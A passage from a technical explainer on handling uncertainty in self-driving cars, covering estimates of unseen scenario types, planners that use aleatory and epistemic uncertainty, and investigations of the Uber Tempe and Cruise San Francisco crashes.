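A list can pass this test and still miss many types that are individually rare but together common. Suppose there are 1,000 further types, each making up 1 in 100,000 scenarios. After 50,000 recordings, about 600 of them would still be missing, together making up 0.6% of all scenarios. The list could still pass with a threshold of 1 in 10,000, because each missing type is rarer than that. The Good–Turing estimate would reveal the problem, because about 300 of the types would have appeared exactly once, and 300 out of 50,000 is 0.6%.

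Hauer and colleagues also state that they assume independent samples, and they warn that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios that occur in the mountains. Developers can sometimes spot such a gap without statistics by comparing the recordings with the design domain. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) ask whether collected scenarios cover all relevant aspects of that domain. If the domain includes snow at night and the database has none, developers can tell that they need to record those conditions without estimating the missing probability.

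Even after a type of situation has been recorded, the recording may not test every version of the software. For example, a recorded lane change may expose an error in one version, but the next version might keep a larger distance and never attempt the manoeuvre. Hauer and colleagues therefore use recordings to find the types of situation and would generate new tests for each version.

### A heavy tail of surprises

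Koopman uses a heavy-tail argument to explain why finding and fixing problems might barely improve safety. He imagines two worlds in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles on average. The first has 100 kinds of surprise, and the second has 100,000. In each world, the developers drive a billion test miles and fix every kind they meet. The table adds the Good–Turing estimate to his figures.

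| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between encounters with one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises in a billion test miles | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds seen | All 100, about ten times each | About 1,000, nearly all once |
| Good–Turing estimate that the next surprise is new | Almost 0% | About 99% |
| Distance between surprises after the fixes | Practically unlimited | 1.01 million miles |

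The total number of surprises is the same in both worlds, so the failure rate before the fixes is also the same. Developers could tell the worlds apart by the share of kinds of surprise seen only once, which they could calculate long before the billionth mile.

Koopman concludes from this possibility, in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), that simply repeating a cycle of driving, failing and fixing may never make cars acceptably safe, and that cars must be able to detect surprises and stay safe when they meet one. His numbers are assumptions, and he puts a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" in his slides. Waymo's low rate of serious injuries is some evidence that developers can make a car much safer than a human driver despite the tail, but it doesn't show how many kinds of surprise are left.

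The argument also assumes that each fix works for only one kind of surprise. Suppose the 100,000 kinds fall into 2,000 groups of 50, and fixing one member fixes the whole group. After a billion miles, the developers would have met about 39% of the groups, and the average distance between surprises would rise to 1.65 million miles. With groups of 500, it would rise to almost 150 million miles. Teaching a car to avoid any solid object in its lane fixes a larger group than adding "delivery robot" to a list of classes. Koopman agrees that generalising from observed surprises will help.

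In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman calls remote assistance the "unlikely hero" of the problem, though he wants developers to take its effectiveness more seriously. A remote assistant can help with a situation that nobody listed in advance, but only if the car detects that it needs help.

### A network with room for unknown objects

Gansch and Adee show how developers could include unknown objects in a safety analysis. They combine evidence theory with a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities linked by conditional probabilities. In their example, a camera system is built to recognise only cars and pedestrians. They assume that 60% of the objects it encounters are cars, 30% are pedestrians and 10% are something else, which they call "unknown". The table gives the probability of each result for each kind of object.

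| Result | Actual car | Actual pedestrian | Unknown object |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Car" | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0 |
| "Pedestrian" | 0.005 | 0.9 | 0 |
| "Car/pedestrian" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| "None" | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.7 |

The "car/pedestrian" row represents the analysts' epistemic uncertainty about how well the classifier tells cars from pedestrians, and is never an actual output of the classifier. The 60/30/10 split is aleatory in this model, and the "unknown" column represents the unknown unknowns. Gansch and Adee distinguish the epistemic uncertainty from the unknown unknowns because the two have different remedies. More observations of cars and pedestrians would reduce the first, while dealing with unknown objects requires studying the roads more broadly and extending the model.

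Suppose the output is "none". Cars produce this result with a probability of $0.6 \times 0.045 = 0.027$, pedestrians with $0.3 \times 0.045 = 0.0135$, and unknown objects with $0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.07$. The chance that the object is unknown is

$$P(\text{unknown} \mid \text{none}) = \frac{0.07}{0.027+0.0135+0.07} = \frac{0.07}{0.1105} \approx 63\%.$$

The probabilities in each column should add up to 1, but the "unknown" column adds up to 0.9, in both the preprint and the version Gansch and Adee published in conference proceedings. The answer rises from 63% to 66% if the missing 0.1 belongs in the "none" row, which would make that entry 0.8, but stays at 63% if it belongs in any other row. Dividing the whole column by 0.9 also gives about 66%.

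The assumed 10% affects the answer far more than the error in the table does. If unknown objects made up 1% of all objects, and there were still two cars for every pedestrian, the answer would fall from 63% to 14%. If they made up 0.1%, the answer would be 1.5%, and "none" would nearly always mean that the system had missed a car or a pedestrian.

Gansch and Adee support the 10% not with data but only with their belief that other objects may exist. That is acceptable for an illustration but not for a safety case. Developers could estimate the figure by having people label a random sample of objects from real drives and counting those that are neither cars nor pedestrians. However, most of these would be cyclists, dogs and other things that the developers already know about, even though the classifier has no class for them.

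A Good–Turing estimate is a better starting point for objects that the developers have never thought of. The 1.2% in the earlier example is a share of unusual events, so it has to be converted to a share of all objects. If one object in 1,000 causes an unusual event, new types make up about 1 in 80,000 objects. If that figure replaces the 10%, the chance that "none" means an object of a new type is only about 0.02%.

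The 0.7 in the "unknown" column has an even weaker basis, because developers can test the classifier only on known substitutes for unknown objects. The network also takes more work to build as it grows. Adding three kinds of weather and two times of day as causes would increase the table from 3 columns of probabilities to 18, including six for unknown objects.

### How often, but not what or how bad

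These methods estimate how often something new will happen, but not what it will be. A 1.2% chance of a new type is the same whether that type is a person with a surfboard or a steel cable stretched across the road at windscreen height. Developers can use the estimate to decide whether another month of driving in the same city is worth the cost, but it can't help them choose a better sensor.

Developers also cannot avoid the question of harm by assuming that every new type of event causes a collision. Suppose a fleet has an unusual event every 10,000 kilometres, and 1.2% of these events are of a new type. The fleet then meets a new type about every 830,000 kilometres. If each caused a collision, the fleet would collide more than four times as often as the German average in the York article, which is one collision per 3.85 million kilometres. The assumption would prevent developers from releasing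 even a car that handled nearly every new type of event safely.

The outcomes of past surprises provide some evidence about harm, since every type on the list was new once. If the fleet's log contains 400 types and no first encounter ended in a collision, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a collision is 3/400, or 0.75% per new type. At one new type every 830,000 kilometres, that gives at most about one such collision per 110 million kilometres.

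This bound assumes that the types of situation not yet encountered are no more dangerous than those already found. That is doubtful, because the fleet meets common types first, and some dangerous things are rare because people work hard to keep them off the road. The bound also counts all collisions equally, whether they scratch a bumper or kill someone.

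## Choosing a manoeuvre under each kind of uncertainty

A car that must choose at once from fixed options, and can trust its probabilities, does not need to know whether an uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic. Suppose that model $m$ in an ensemble has weight $w_m$ and gives a collision the probability $p_m$. If a collision costs $C$, the expected loss from driving on is

$$\sum_m w_m\, p_m\, C = \bar p\, C ,$$

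where $\bar p$ is the predictive probability. Ten equally weighted networks that all output 10% therefore lead to the same choice as nine that output zero and one that outputs 100%.

The kind of uncertainty can change the choice of manoeuvre if the car can learn something before committing to one, if its models may be wrong, or if a whole fleet repeats the same choice.

### What a second look is worth

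In an invented example, an object ahead has a 10% chance of leading to a collision. The penalty is 100 for a collision, 4 for stopping (mostly because of the delay) and 1 for slowing down to look. The table gives the average penalty for each choice.

| Choice | If looking settles the question | If looking reveals nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 10 | 10 |
| Stop at once | 4 | 4 |
| Slow down to look, then choose | 1.4 | 5 |

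Suppose slowing down to look carries a penalty of 1 and stopping carries a penalty of 4. If looking settles whether the car needs to stop, it will have to stop only 10% of the time, so the expected penalty is 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 and the car should slow down. If looking reveals nothing, the risk is still 10% and the car has to stop anyway, for a total penalty of 5, so it should stop at once.

The value of information is how much knowing more would lower the expected loss, before subtracting the loss added by finding out. Here it is 4 − 0.4 = 3.6 for a look that always settles the question. A less reliable look is still worthwhile if it settles the question more than 28% of the time, since 0.28 × 3.6 is about 1, the loss added by looking. If the look wrongly clears 5% of dangerous objects, the expected loss rises from 1.4 to about 1.9. If it wrongly clears more than 27% of them, stopping at once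 has a lower expected loss.

The label "epistemic" is only a rough guide to whether further observation will help, because the evidence may arrive too late for the car to use. Waiting can also resolve aleatory uncertainty. After two seconds, for example, the car can see whether a pedestrian at the kerb has stepped out and no longer has to predict it.

Slowing down also makes a collision less harmful. If it reduces the collision penalty from 100 to 25, slowing down and driving past has an average penalty of 3.5, which is lower than the penalty for stopping, even if the look provides no new information.

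When all the cars in a fleet are uncertain about the same fact, they can all fail together, but a single observation is also more valuable because it can inform every car. Suppose there are 1,000 encounters with a new type of object, and the 10% is the chance that the whole type is dangerous. If one look settles this and the other cars receive the result, the average total loss is 1 + 1,000 × 0.4 = 401. If each object is instead dangerous or harmless independently of the others, a car has to look in every encounter, and the total is 1,000 × (1 + 0.4) = 1,400.

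### Limits on collision probability and tail risk

Planning methods differ in how they use an estimate of uncertainty.

| Method | Inputs | Rule | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint | Probability distributions of objects' positions | Choose the cheapest path whose collision probability is below a limit | A path, or none | Finds no path in a crowded scene |
| Tail-risk measure | A distribution of losses or clearances | Judge each path by the average of its worst outcomes | A path | Relies on the least-known part of the distribution |
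| Planning over beliefs | Probabilities of hidden facts, and what each action might reveal | Minimise expected loss over a sequence of actions and observations | A plan that branches on what the car sees | Takes too long to compute |
| Worst case across an ensemble | Each network's score for each path | Choose the path whose lowest score is highest | A path | One bad network can rule out a good path |
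| Minimal-risk manoeuvre | Faults and alarms | Switch to a fallback when normal driving is no longer safe | A stop, in the lane or somewhere safer | Stops in a dangerous place |

A chance constraint, which keeps the probability of a collision below a chosen limit, is the most direct way to use the variances from a perception network. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles by Quantifying Uncertainties*, built a lidar detector that estimates epistemic uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout and aleatory uncertainty with learned variance. Their planner grows a tree of possible paths from the car's position and checks each path against the constraint. They report that, in the CARLA driving simulator, it outperformed planners that ignored perception uncertainty.

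The limit determines how much room the car leaves. Suppose the error in a pedestrian's sideways position is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.33 metres. To be 99% sure of staying clear on that side, the car must add about 0.8 metres to its gap. With a standard deviation of 2 metres it must add 4.7 metres, which is more than the width of a typical lane. These added distances are the same whether the variance is aleatory or epistemic.

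Calculating the collision probability for a whole path is slow, so *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead enlarges each obstacle by a margin and then plans as if its position were certain. The margin is set to contain the obstacle's position error with a chosen probability. If the standard deviation is 0.3 metres in each direction and the chosen probability is 95%, the margin is 0.67 metres on every side. The probability applies to each obstacle separately, so with ten obstacles and independent errors, there is a 40% chance that at least one error exceeds its margin.

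A limit on collision probability does not distinguish scraping a bin from badly injuring a child. Tail-risk measures take severity into account. The most common one, conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average loss over the worst outcomes, for example the worst 5%. Suppose the object in the earlier example has only a 1% chance of causing a collision. Driving on then has an expected loss of 1, compared with 4 for stopping. But collisions make up a fifth of the worst 5% of outcomes, so the CVaR of driving on is 20, and a planner using CVaR stops.

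For a yes-or-no danger with a probability below 5%, this rule is equivalent to multiplying the collision penalty by 20. Developers who want that much caution could set the higher penalty directly, which would make the assumption easier to inspect. The tail measure is more useful for quantities that vary by degree, such as the clearance between two cars. If the clearance is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of the worst 5% is $\mu - 2.06\,\sigma$. For a mean clearance of 3 metres, that average is about 2 metres if the standard deviation is 0.5 metres, and about 0.9 metres if it is 1 metre.

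A planner can keep a large clearance in the worst cases and still be unsafe if its model leaves something out. Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, simulated a car merging into a lane beside a human driver. Of the five planners they compared, a tail-risk planner that did not model the driver's character kept the largest clearance in the worst 5% of cases, about 2.1 metres, but it also had the most collisions, in 3.2% of runs.

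### Hidden pedestrians and hidden intentions

A planner can also represent what it doesn't know as a belief, a set of probabilities that it updates after each observation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody is standing behind a parked van, equally likely to be at any point in the hidden space. The car moves to the left, which reveals half of that space, and sees nobody. The probability that somebody is in the other half is

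$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9} \approx 5.3\% .$$

With the costs from the earlier example, the car should stop whenever the probability exceeds 4%, so it still has to stop. Moving left to look added a cost of 1 and had no benefit, because it could not have changed the decision. If moving left revealed 80% of the space, an empty view would lower the probability to 2.2% and the car could drive on. Moving left and then choosing would have an average cost of 3.3, compared with 4 for stopping at once. A belief-based planner makes this calculation before the car moves left.

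The calculation grows quickly because the planner has to consider every action, every observation that could follow it, and every further action. Li and colleagues note that real-world uses of such planners remain very limited when positions and speeds can take any value. A simpler alternative is to assume that somebody is always behind the van. If a pedestrian could first become visible 10 metres ahead, and the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared after a half-second delay, it can stop in time from speeds up to about 28 km/h. This rule needs no probability estimate, but it slows the car at every parked van, even on an empty street.

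Other drivers' intentions are hidden too. Wang and colleagues represent a driver's character as one number, from cooperative to aggressive, which the planner estimates from how the driver reacts. They convert the variance $P$ of this estimate into a "clarity" of $1/(1+P)$, which rises from 0.5 to 0.8 as the variance falls from 1 to 0.25.

Low clarity adds a penalty to the plan, which the planner can reduce by edging forward to see whether the other driver yields. It also increases the required clearance in proportion to $P$. Both effects fade as the estimate improves, so the planner needs no separate rule for when to stop probing. The planner is designed to add an extra safety margin for uncertainty about the driver's character, which is epistemic, but not for random variation in the driver's movements.

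The design assumes that a driver's character stays the same throughout the encounter and that the variance is accurate. If a driver yields at first and then changes their mind, the car may already have given up most of its extra margin.

Wang and colleagues compared their planner with four others in 5,000 simulated encounters between two vehicles, half of them merges and half crossings at junctions without traffic lights. Their planner succeeded in 94.6% of merges and 93.2% of crossings, and collided in 1.2% and 1.4%. The closest competitor collided in 1.4% and 1.6%, or one more collision per 500 runs in each setting, but finished half a second to a second faster. They used that competitor's published settings but tuned the other three for the test. The results are therefore weak evidence that the new planner is safer than its closest rival. The new planner's solver took 0.32 seconds for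 merges and 0.65 seconds for crossings, longer than the simulation's 0.1-second time step, and Wang and colleagues leave real-time operation to future work.

### When the networks disagree

If the models may be wrong, averaging them is harder to defend, and a planner can give more weight to the least favourable one. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of this idea in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*. They trained an ensemble of networks to imitate an expert driver. Each network scores a path by how likely an expert would be to take it, and the planner combines the scores.

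The method of combining them can change the choice. In this invented example, three networks score three paths.

| Path | Scores | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake | 0.9, 0.9, 0.01 | **0.60** | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Follow slowly | 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.57 | **0.53** | 0.3 |
| Stop | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | **0.4** |

An ordinary average favours overtaking, even though one network gives a very low probability that an expert would do it, while the worst-case rule favours stopping. Filos and colleagues tested the worst-case rule and another they call "model averaging", which averages the logarithms of the scores. This is equivalent to using the geometric mean, so it also heavily penalises a path that any single network scores very low. Neither rule uses the predictive probability alone, so disagreement between the networks can change the action.

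The first test of the rules used recorded drives from nuScenes. It was an open-loop test, in which the software only proposes a path and the researchers compare it with the human driver's path. In Boston, the average distance between the two paths was 3.64 metres for a single network, 3.39 for the averaging rule and 3.29 for the worst-case rule. An open-loop test cannot show whether the car would have recovered from its own mistakes, because the proposed path never affects what happens next.

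In the second test, the software drove in the CARLA simulator. The networks had learned from the simulator's autopilot in one town, which had no roundabouts, hills or unusually angled turns. The table gives the share of runs in which the car reached its destination without an infraction.

| Planner | Unusual turns (70 runs) | Hills (40 runs) | Roundabouts (50 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 74% | 70% | 20% |
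| Ensemble, highest score | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Ensemble, averaged logarithms | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 87% | 88% | 42% |

Taking the highest score from the ensemble worked no better overall than using one network, so the improvement came from penalising disagreement and not merely from having more networks. The worst-case and averaging rules each succeeded in 117 of the 160 runs, and both failed at most of the roundabouts. An ensemble can steer the car away from paths on which its members disagree, but this does not help if none of them gives the right path a high score.

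*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction and Application in Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examines which kinds of uncertainty a planner should take into account. It divides aleatory uncertainty into a short-term part, such as small random changes in speed, and a long-term part, such as whether a vehicle will turn left or go straight. For epistemic uncertainty, it uses five networks, each trained on a different random selection of the data. Each network predicts four possible manoeuvres for every road user, with a probability for each manoeuvre and a Gaussian around each predicted position. The planner therefore considers 20 possible futures per road user.

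For each future, the software multiplies the probability of a collision by the expected harm. It then combines the risks across manoeuvres and across networks, by averaging or by taking the highest, and uses the result to choose from 241 candidate paths. Shao and colleagues tested different versions in about 400 simulated scenarios from the CommonRoad benchmark.

| Uncertainty used by the planner | Reached the target | Collided |
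|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 20.6% |
| Short-term | 83.9% | 15.4% |
| Short-term and long-term | 86.7% | 12.5% |
| Short-term and epistemic, highest risk across networks | 88.5% | 10.7% |
| All three, average risk across networks | 91.4% | 7.8% |
| All three, highest risk across networks | 90.9% | 8.3% |

Including each kind of uncertainty improved the results. The cars' average speed also rose slightly, so they did not avoid collisions simply by driving more slowly. With all three kinds included, the results of averaging across networks and of taking the highest risk differed by only about two scenarios. As in the work of Filos and colleagues, using the disagreement between networks mattered more than the choice between the two rules.

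How the software passes epistemic uncertainty to the planner also matters. When Shao and colleagues merged the five short-term predictions into one Gaussian with the correct total variance, the success rate was 84.6%. It was 84.9% when they left out the spread between the networks, so the extra variance did not help. Keeping the predictions separate and checking each candidate path against all of them raised the rate to between 87.5% and 88.5%. A likely reason is that a merged Gaussian can be centred where none of the networks predicts anyone will be. If half the networks predict that a cyclist will pass on the left and half on the right, the merged prediction is centred between the two paths.

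Accounting for epistemic uncertainty helped most when perception was poor. Shao and colleagues hid some road users and added strong noise to the measured movements of the others. The success rate fell from 86.7% to 81.2% for the planner that used only short-term and long-term aleatory uncertainty, but from 88.5% to 86.5% for the one that used short-term and epistemic uncertainty. Adding long-term uncertainty to the second planner no longer helped, and the version with all three succeeded in 85.9% of scenarios.

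The three estimates do not isolate three separate causes because, as Shao and colleagues point out, a network trained to estimate only short-term uncertainty may absorb some of the others. Their experiment supports giving the planner several possible futures more strongly than it supports the labels on those futures. Even the best version collided in nearly 8% of scenarios, which would be unacceptable on a road.

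### Asking for help and falling back

A car that cannot resolve an uncertainty by itself may be able to get help. In simulations by Filos and colleagues, when the variance of the networks' scores exceeded a threshold, the planner requested a path from an expert, CARLA's autopilot, then followed the path and learned from it. The success rate rose with the number of demonstrations, but Filos and colleagues warn that the method needs many of them and can lose what it learned earlier.

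A threshold on uncertainty takes no account of whether the answer would change anything. A strange object in a field may be highly uncertain and irrelevant, while a small doubt about an object in the lane may decide whether the car can pass. Chen and colleagues therefore propose "expected planning gain", which estimates how much better the car's plan would be if the uncertainty disappeared:

$$\mathrm{EPG} = E\!\left[\frac{J_{\text{base}} - J(\xi)}{J_{\text{base}}}\right].$$

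Here $J_{\text{base}}$ is the cost of the best plan when the car treats uncertain objects cautiously, and $J(\xi)$ is the cost of the best plan if the true scene were $\xi$. The software samples many possible scenes, plans a path for each and averages the reductions in cost. In the example of the object ahead, the cautious plan is to stop, which has a cost of 4. Knowing the true scene would lower the cost to zero in 90% of cases and leave it at 4 in the rest, so the expected planning gain is 90%.

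The car then queries a larger vision-language model in the cloud only if the gain justifies the query and the delay, and if the answer is expected to arrive before the car reaches the object. The onboard planner still controls the car and can reject the cloud model's advice. The measure does not depend on whether an uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic. It is close to what Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend, because it bases the importance of an uncertainty on the decision.

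Chen and colleagues compared their method in CARLA with never querying the cloud and with querying it at fixed intervals. The table gives average finish times in seconds.

| Scenario | No queries | Fixed intervals | Expected planning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four unknown objects, target speed 6 m/s | 25.9 | 24.1 | 22.4 |
| No unknown objects, 3 m/s | 42.5 | 42.3 | 43.0 |
| One unknown object, 3 m/s | 48.1 | 44.0 | 44.9 |
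| Two unknown objects, 3 m/s | 55.4 | 47.6 | 45.4 |
| Crossroads with an unknown moving truck | Failed | 23.4 | 17.3 |

In the first scenario, the new method made two queries and the fixed schedule made four. At the crossroads, the car using the fixed schedule followed the slow truck to the end, while the car using the new method made another query and overtook it. With one unknown object or none, the fixed schedule was slightly faster, and Chen and colleagues do not claim that their method is always better.

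However, the experiments did not compare querying the cloud based on planning gain with querying it whenever perception is uncertain, which would have been the natural test of the paper's title. The results show that well-timed queries beat queries on a fixed schedule in the harder scenarios, but not that planning gain is a better trigger than perceptual uncertainty alone.

The formula can also undervalue warnings. Suppose the onboard software wrongly treats an object as harmless, and learning the truth would make the car stop instead of driving on smoothly. This registers as a loss because the formula compares the best plan for each scene without evaluating the original plan in the true scene. A proper value of information would include the benefit of avoiding a collision. Chen and colleagues' cautious treatment of obstacles makes such cases less common, but their sampled scenes vary only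 the positions of objects the car has already detected.

Their first filter has a similar weakness. It marks an object as possibly unknown if the detector's confidence is below a threshold, and it caught only 61% of the detections from unknown classes in the test data. The cloud model had also been trained on every class that the onboard model had not, so the experiments do not include an object that was new to both models.

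If no help arrives in time, the car may need a minimal-risk manoeuvre. The trigger can be a failed sensor, weather outside the design domain, or an uncertainty that the car can neither reduce nor tolerate. Stopping at once isn't always the safest option. As an invented example, suppose a car standing in a motorway lane has a 1 in 1,000 chance per minute of being hit, and help takes 20 minutes to arrive. The total risk is about 2%. If the car could drive slowly to a lay-by 300 metres away at a total risk of 0.3%, it should do so despite its uncertainty.

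The kind of uncertainty that makes a car stop affects how soon it can move again. If the car doesn't recognise a delivery robot, a remote assistant who does can send it on its way within seconds. If heavy rain has made the lidar readings too noisy, an assistant looking at the same readings may not be able to interpret them any better than the car can, and the car then has to wait for the rain to ease. A fallback that depends on the affected sensor may not work at all, so developers need to check that the car can still find a safe place to stop without it.

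### The cost of caution

Every planning rule needs a penalty for caution. If the penalty is 4 for a stop and 100 for a collision, the car should stop when the probability of a collision exceeds 4%. These penalties treat a collision as only 25 times as bad as a stop. If it were 10,000 times as bad, the threshold would fall to 1 in 10,000. At such a low threshold, even a small error in the estimated probability can cause a lot of needless braking. For example, if the true risk from plastic bags is 1 in a million and the network estimates it at 1 in 1,000, the car will stop for every bag.

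Braking also endangers the traffic behind. Suppose two cars travel at 50 km/h, 15 metres apart. The first car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard. The second car travels 21 metres before it begins to brake, so it hits the first. If the first car brakes at only 2 metres per second squared, the same response from the driver behind keeps the gap from closing by more than about 3 metres. A planner should therefore take the following car into account when evaluating a stop, and brake gently for weak alarms when there is time. None of these six groups reports testing its planner on public roads, so their results give little evidence of how often human drivers would hit a cautious car from behind.

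Too much caution can also leave the car unable to move, which robotics researchers call the frozen robot problem. This happened in Chen and colleagues' crossroads scenario, where the car without cloud queries kept wide margins around an unknown doghouse and an unknown truck. The planner could not find a feasible path between them, and the car failed near the turning point every time.

A car may also swerve to avoid places it is merely unsure about. The planner in *SUPER-AD* (Ryu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) scores every small patch of ground from 0 to 1 for how safely the car can drive there. The score moves towards 0.5 as aleatory uncertainty grows, and the planner judges each path by its lowest-scoring patch. To discourage swerves around uncertain areas, training includes a penalty for straying from the lane centre. *SUPER-AD* reports strong results on NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded scenes.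 Other road users in these scenes do not react to the car, so the benchmark cannot measure how an unexpected swerve would affect them.

Wang and colleagues provide the clearest figures on the trade-off between caution and progress. They removed parts of their planner and repeated the merging and junction simulations under 240 combinations of conditions.

| Planner | Succeeded | Collided | Average time |
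|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores uncertainty | 78.4% | 5.6% | 5.0 s |
| Tail-risk limit with a fixed margin | 86.7% | 0.5% | 7.9 s |
| Probes, but does not adapt its margin | 88.2% | 2.1% | 6.2 s |
| Probes and adapts its margin | 92.9% | 0.9% | 5.6 s |

Wang and colleagues prefer the adaptive planner, which had the highest success rate and was much faster than the fixed-margin planner. But the fixed-margin planner had the fewest collisions. It had 4 fewer per 1,000 runs than the adaptive planner and took 2.3 seconds longer per run. That is less than ten minutes of extra driving for each collision avoided, which most passengers would gladly accept.

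The comparison leaves out the runs that ended in neither success nor a collision. These made up 12.8% of runs with the fixed margin and 6.2% with the adaptive one. Caution cannot explain all of them, since 16% of runs ended this way with the planner that ignored uncertainty. The fixed margin would be the better choice for a road if most of its extra unfinished runs were short waits. If they were blocked junctions, much of the delay would fall on the drivers stuck behind the car, and some of them might take risks to get past it.

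## Classifying the uncertainty behind real failures

The cause investigators assign to a crash affects what developers change afterwards. Developers may buy a better lidar if investigators blame weak sensor data, and will collect more images if investigators blame the training images. If the diagnosis is wrong, the real cause can remain in every car in the fleet.

### Six questions for an investigation

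An investigator can follow a failure through the car in the order in which the software processed it.

1. What did the sensors record?
2. What did perception report, moment by moment?
3. Which possibilities could the software represent?
4. What uncertainty reached the planner?
5. What did the planner do, and under which rule?
6. Which changes would have altered the outcome?

The answers to the early questions narrow the later ones. For example, if the raw lidar data show a pedestrian who is missing from the list of objects, the sensor worked and the failure was in perception. Engineers can answer the last question by replaying the recorded drive with one change at a time. The answer is usually a list, because several changes might each have prevented the crash.

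The investigator can then sort the findings into four causes: variation in the world, a lack of training or test data, a possibility missing from the model, and an ordinary design or organisational fault. The last is not a kind of uncertainty, because the developers could have found the fault with what they already knew. One crash can have all four causes, and the investigator can record "cannot tell" for any of them.

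### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The main record is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The table summarizes its timeline.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Car's response |
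|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
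| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Holds back emergency braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

In the Uber crash, radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, the lidar followed her from then on, and the system reported no sensor failure. The introduction to uncertainty in ETN-SAS mentions the crash while warning about blinded sensors and blind spots, but the NTSB's timeline does not support blaming the sensors. A developer who accepted that diagnosis would have bought sensors that the car did not need.

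The changing classes caused harm by disrupting path prediction. The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its class, which for a vehicle or a bicycle was to continue along its lane. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the object's past positions. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. The software could predict that a person would cross outside a crosswalk only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

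The car had time to stop. According to the logged speeds, it was about 50 metres away when it first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. It needed about 42 metres to stop within its own braking limits.

When the software finally recognised an emergency, it waited one second for the operator to act or for a better plan, a delay Uber had designed to avoid braking for false alarms. If braking within its limits could no longer prevent a crash, the software would not brake hard just to make the crash less severe. About 22 metres remained when the delay began. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from that point, with the faster build-up that Uber later allowed, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 23 mph, assuming the brakes responded at once.

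Chance played a small part in this crash. Nobody could have predicted that the woman would cross there at that moment, but the car had a clear view of her for more than five seconds.

A lack of training data may explain why the classes kept changing, since a person pushing a bicycle looks like neither a typical pedestrian nor a typical cyclist. Noisy measurements at night could also have caused the changes. Distinguishing these two explanations would require the training data and the network's class probabilities, and the NTSB's timeline includes neither. More driving on the same route would probably not have helped much, because Uber's cars had already driven it about 50,000 times.

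Uber's software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Yet its vehicle operators told the NTSB that they routinely met such pedestrians, and their training included motorised dummies that simulated them. In Madala and Do's terms, jaywalking was known to the engineers but unknown to the vehicle.

Discarding past positions and delaying the brakes were design faults. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movement and found that, assuming ideal sensors, its system would have avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

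The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because of her phone, which was streaming a television show. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing causes. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier.

Uber later changed its system to keep an object's past positions when the object's class changed, and to treat crossing as a possible goal. It also removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's braking system on. In Uber's own simulation, software from September 2018 recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. The simulation tested a whole new version of the software, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed. Uber also reported that removing the delay caused no extra false alarms, but it was testing at no more than 25 mph, compared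 with 45 mph before the crash.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from Exponent's report and a law firm's review.

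The first impact and the dragging need separate labels. Cruise describes the first impact as unavoidable, but Koopman, citing Exponent's analysis, writes that the car could have avoided the pedestrian completely by braking as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. The car sent its braking command about half a second after she entered the lane and had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her.

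The distance the Nissan would throw the pedestrian was random for any practical model, but it was foreseeable that the Nissan might hit her. The robotaxi had tracked both, and 4.8 seconds before its own impact, the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. Its software modeled both objects but did not consider that two other road users might collide with each other.

The software also lost track of the pedestrian after the Nissan hit her, classifying and tracking her only intermittently from two seconds before the robotaxi struck her. It eventually braked because it detected occupied space ahead, which it treated as a possible vulnerable person. This general rule did not require a correct classification, but it triggered braking late.

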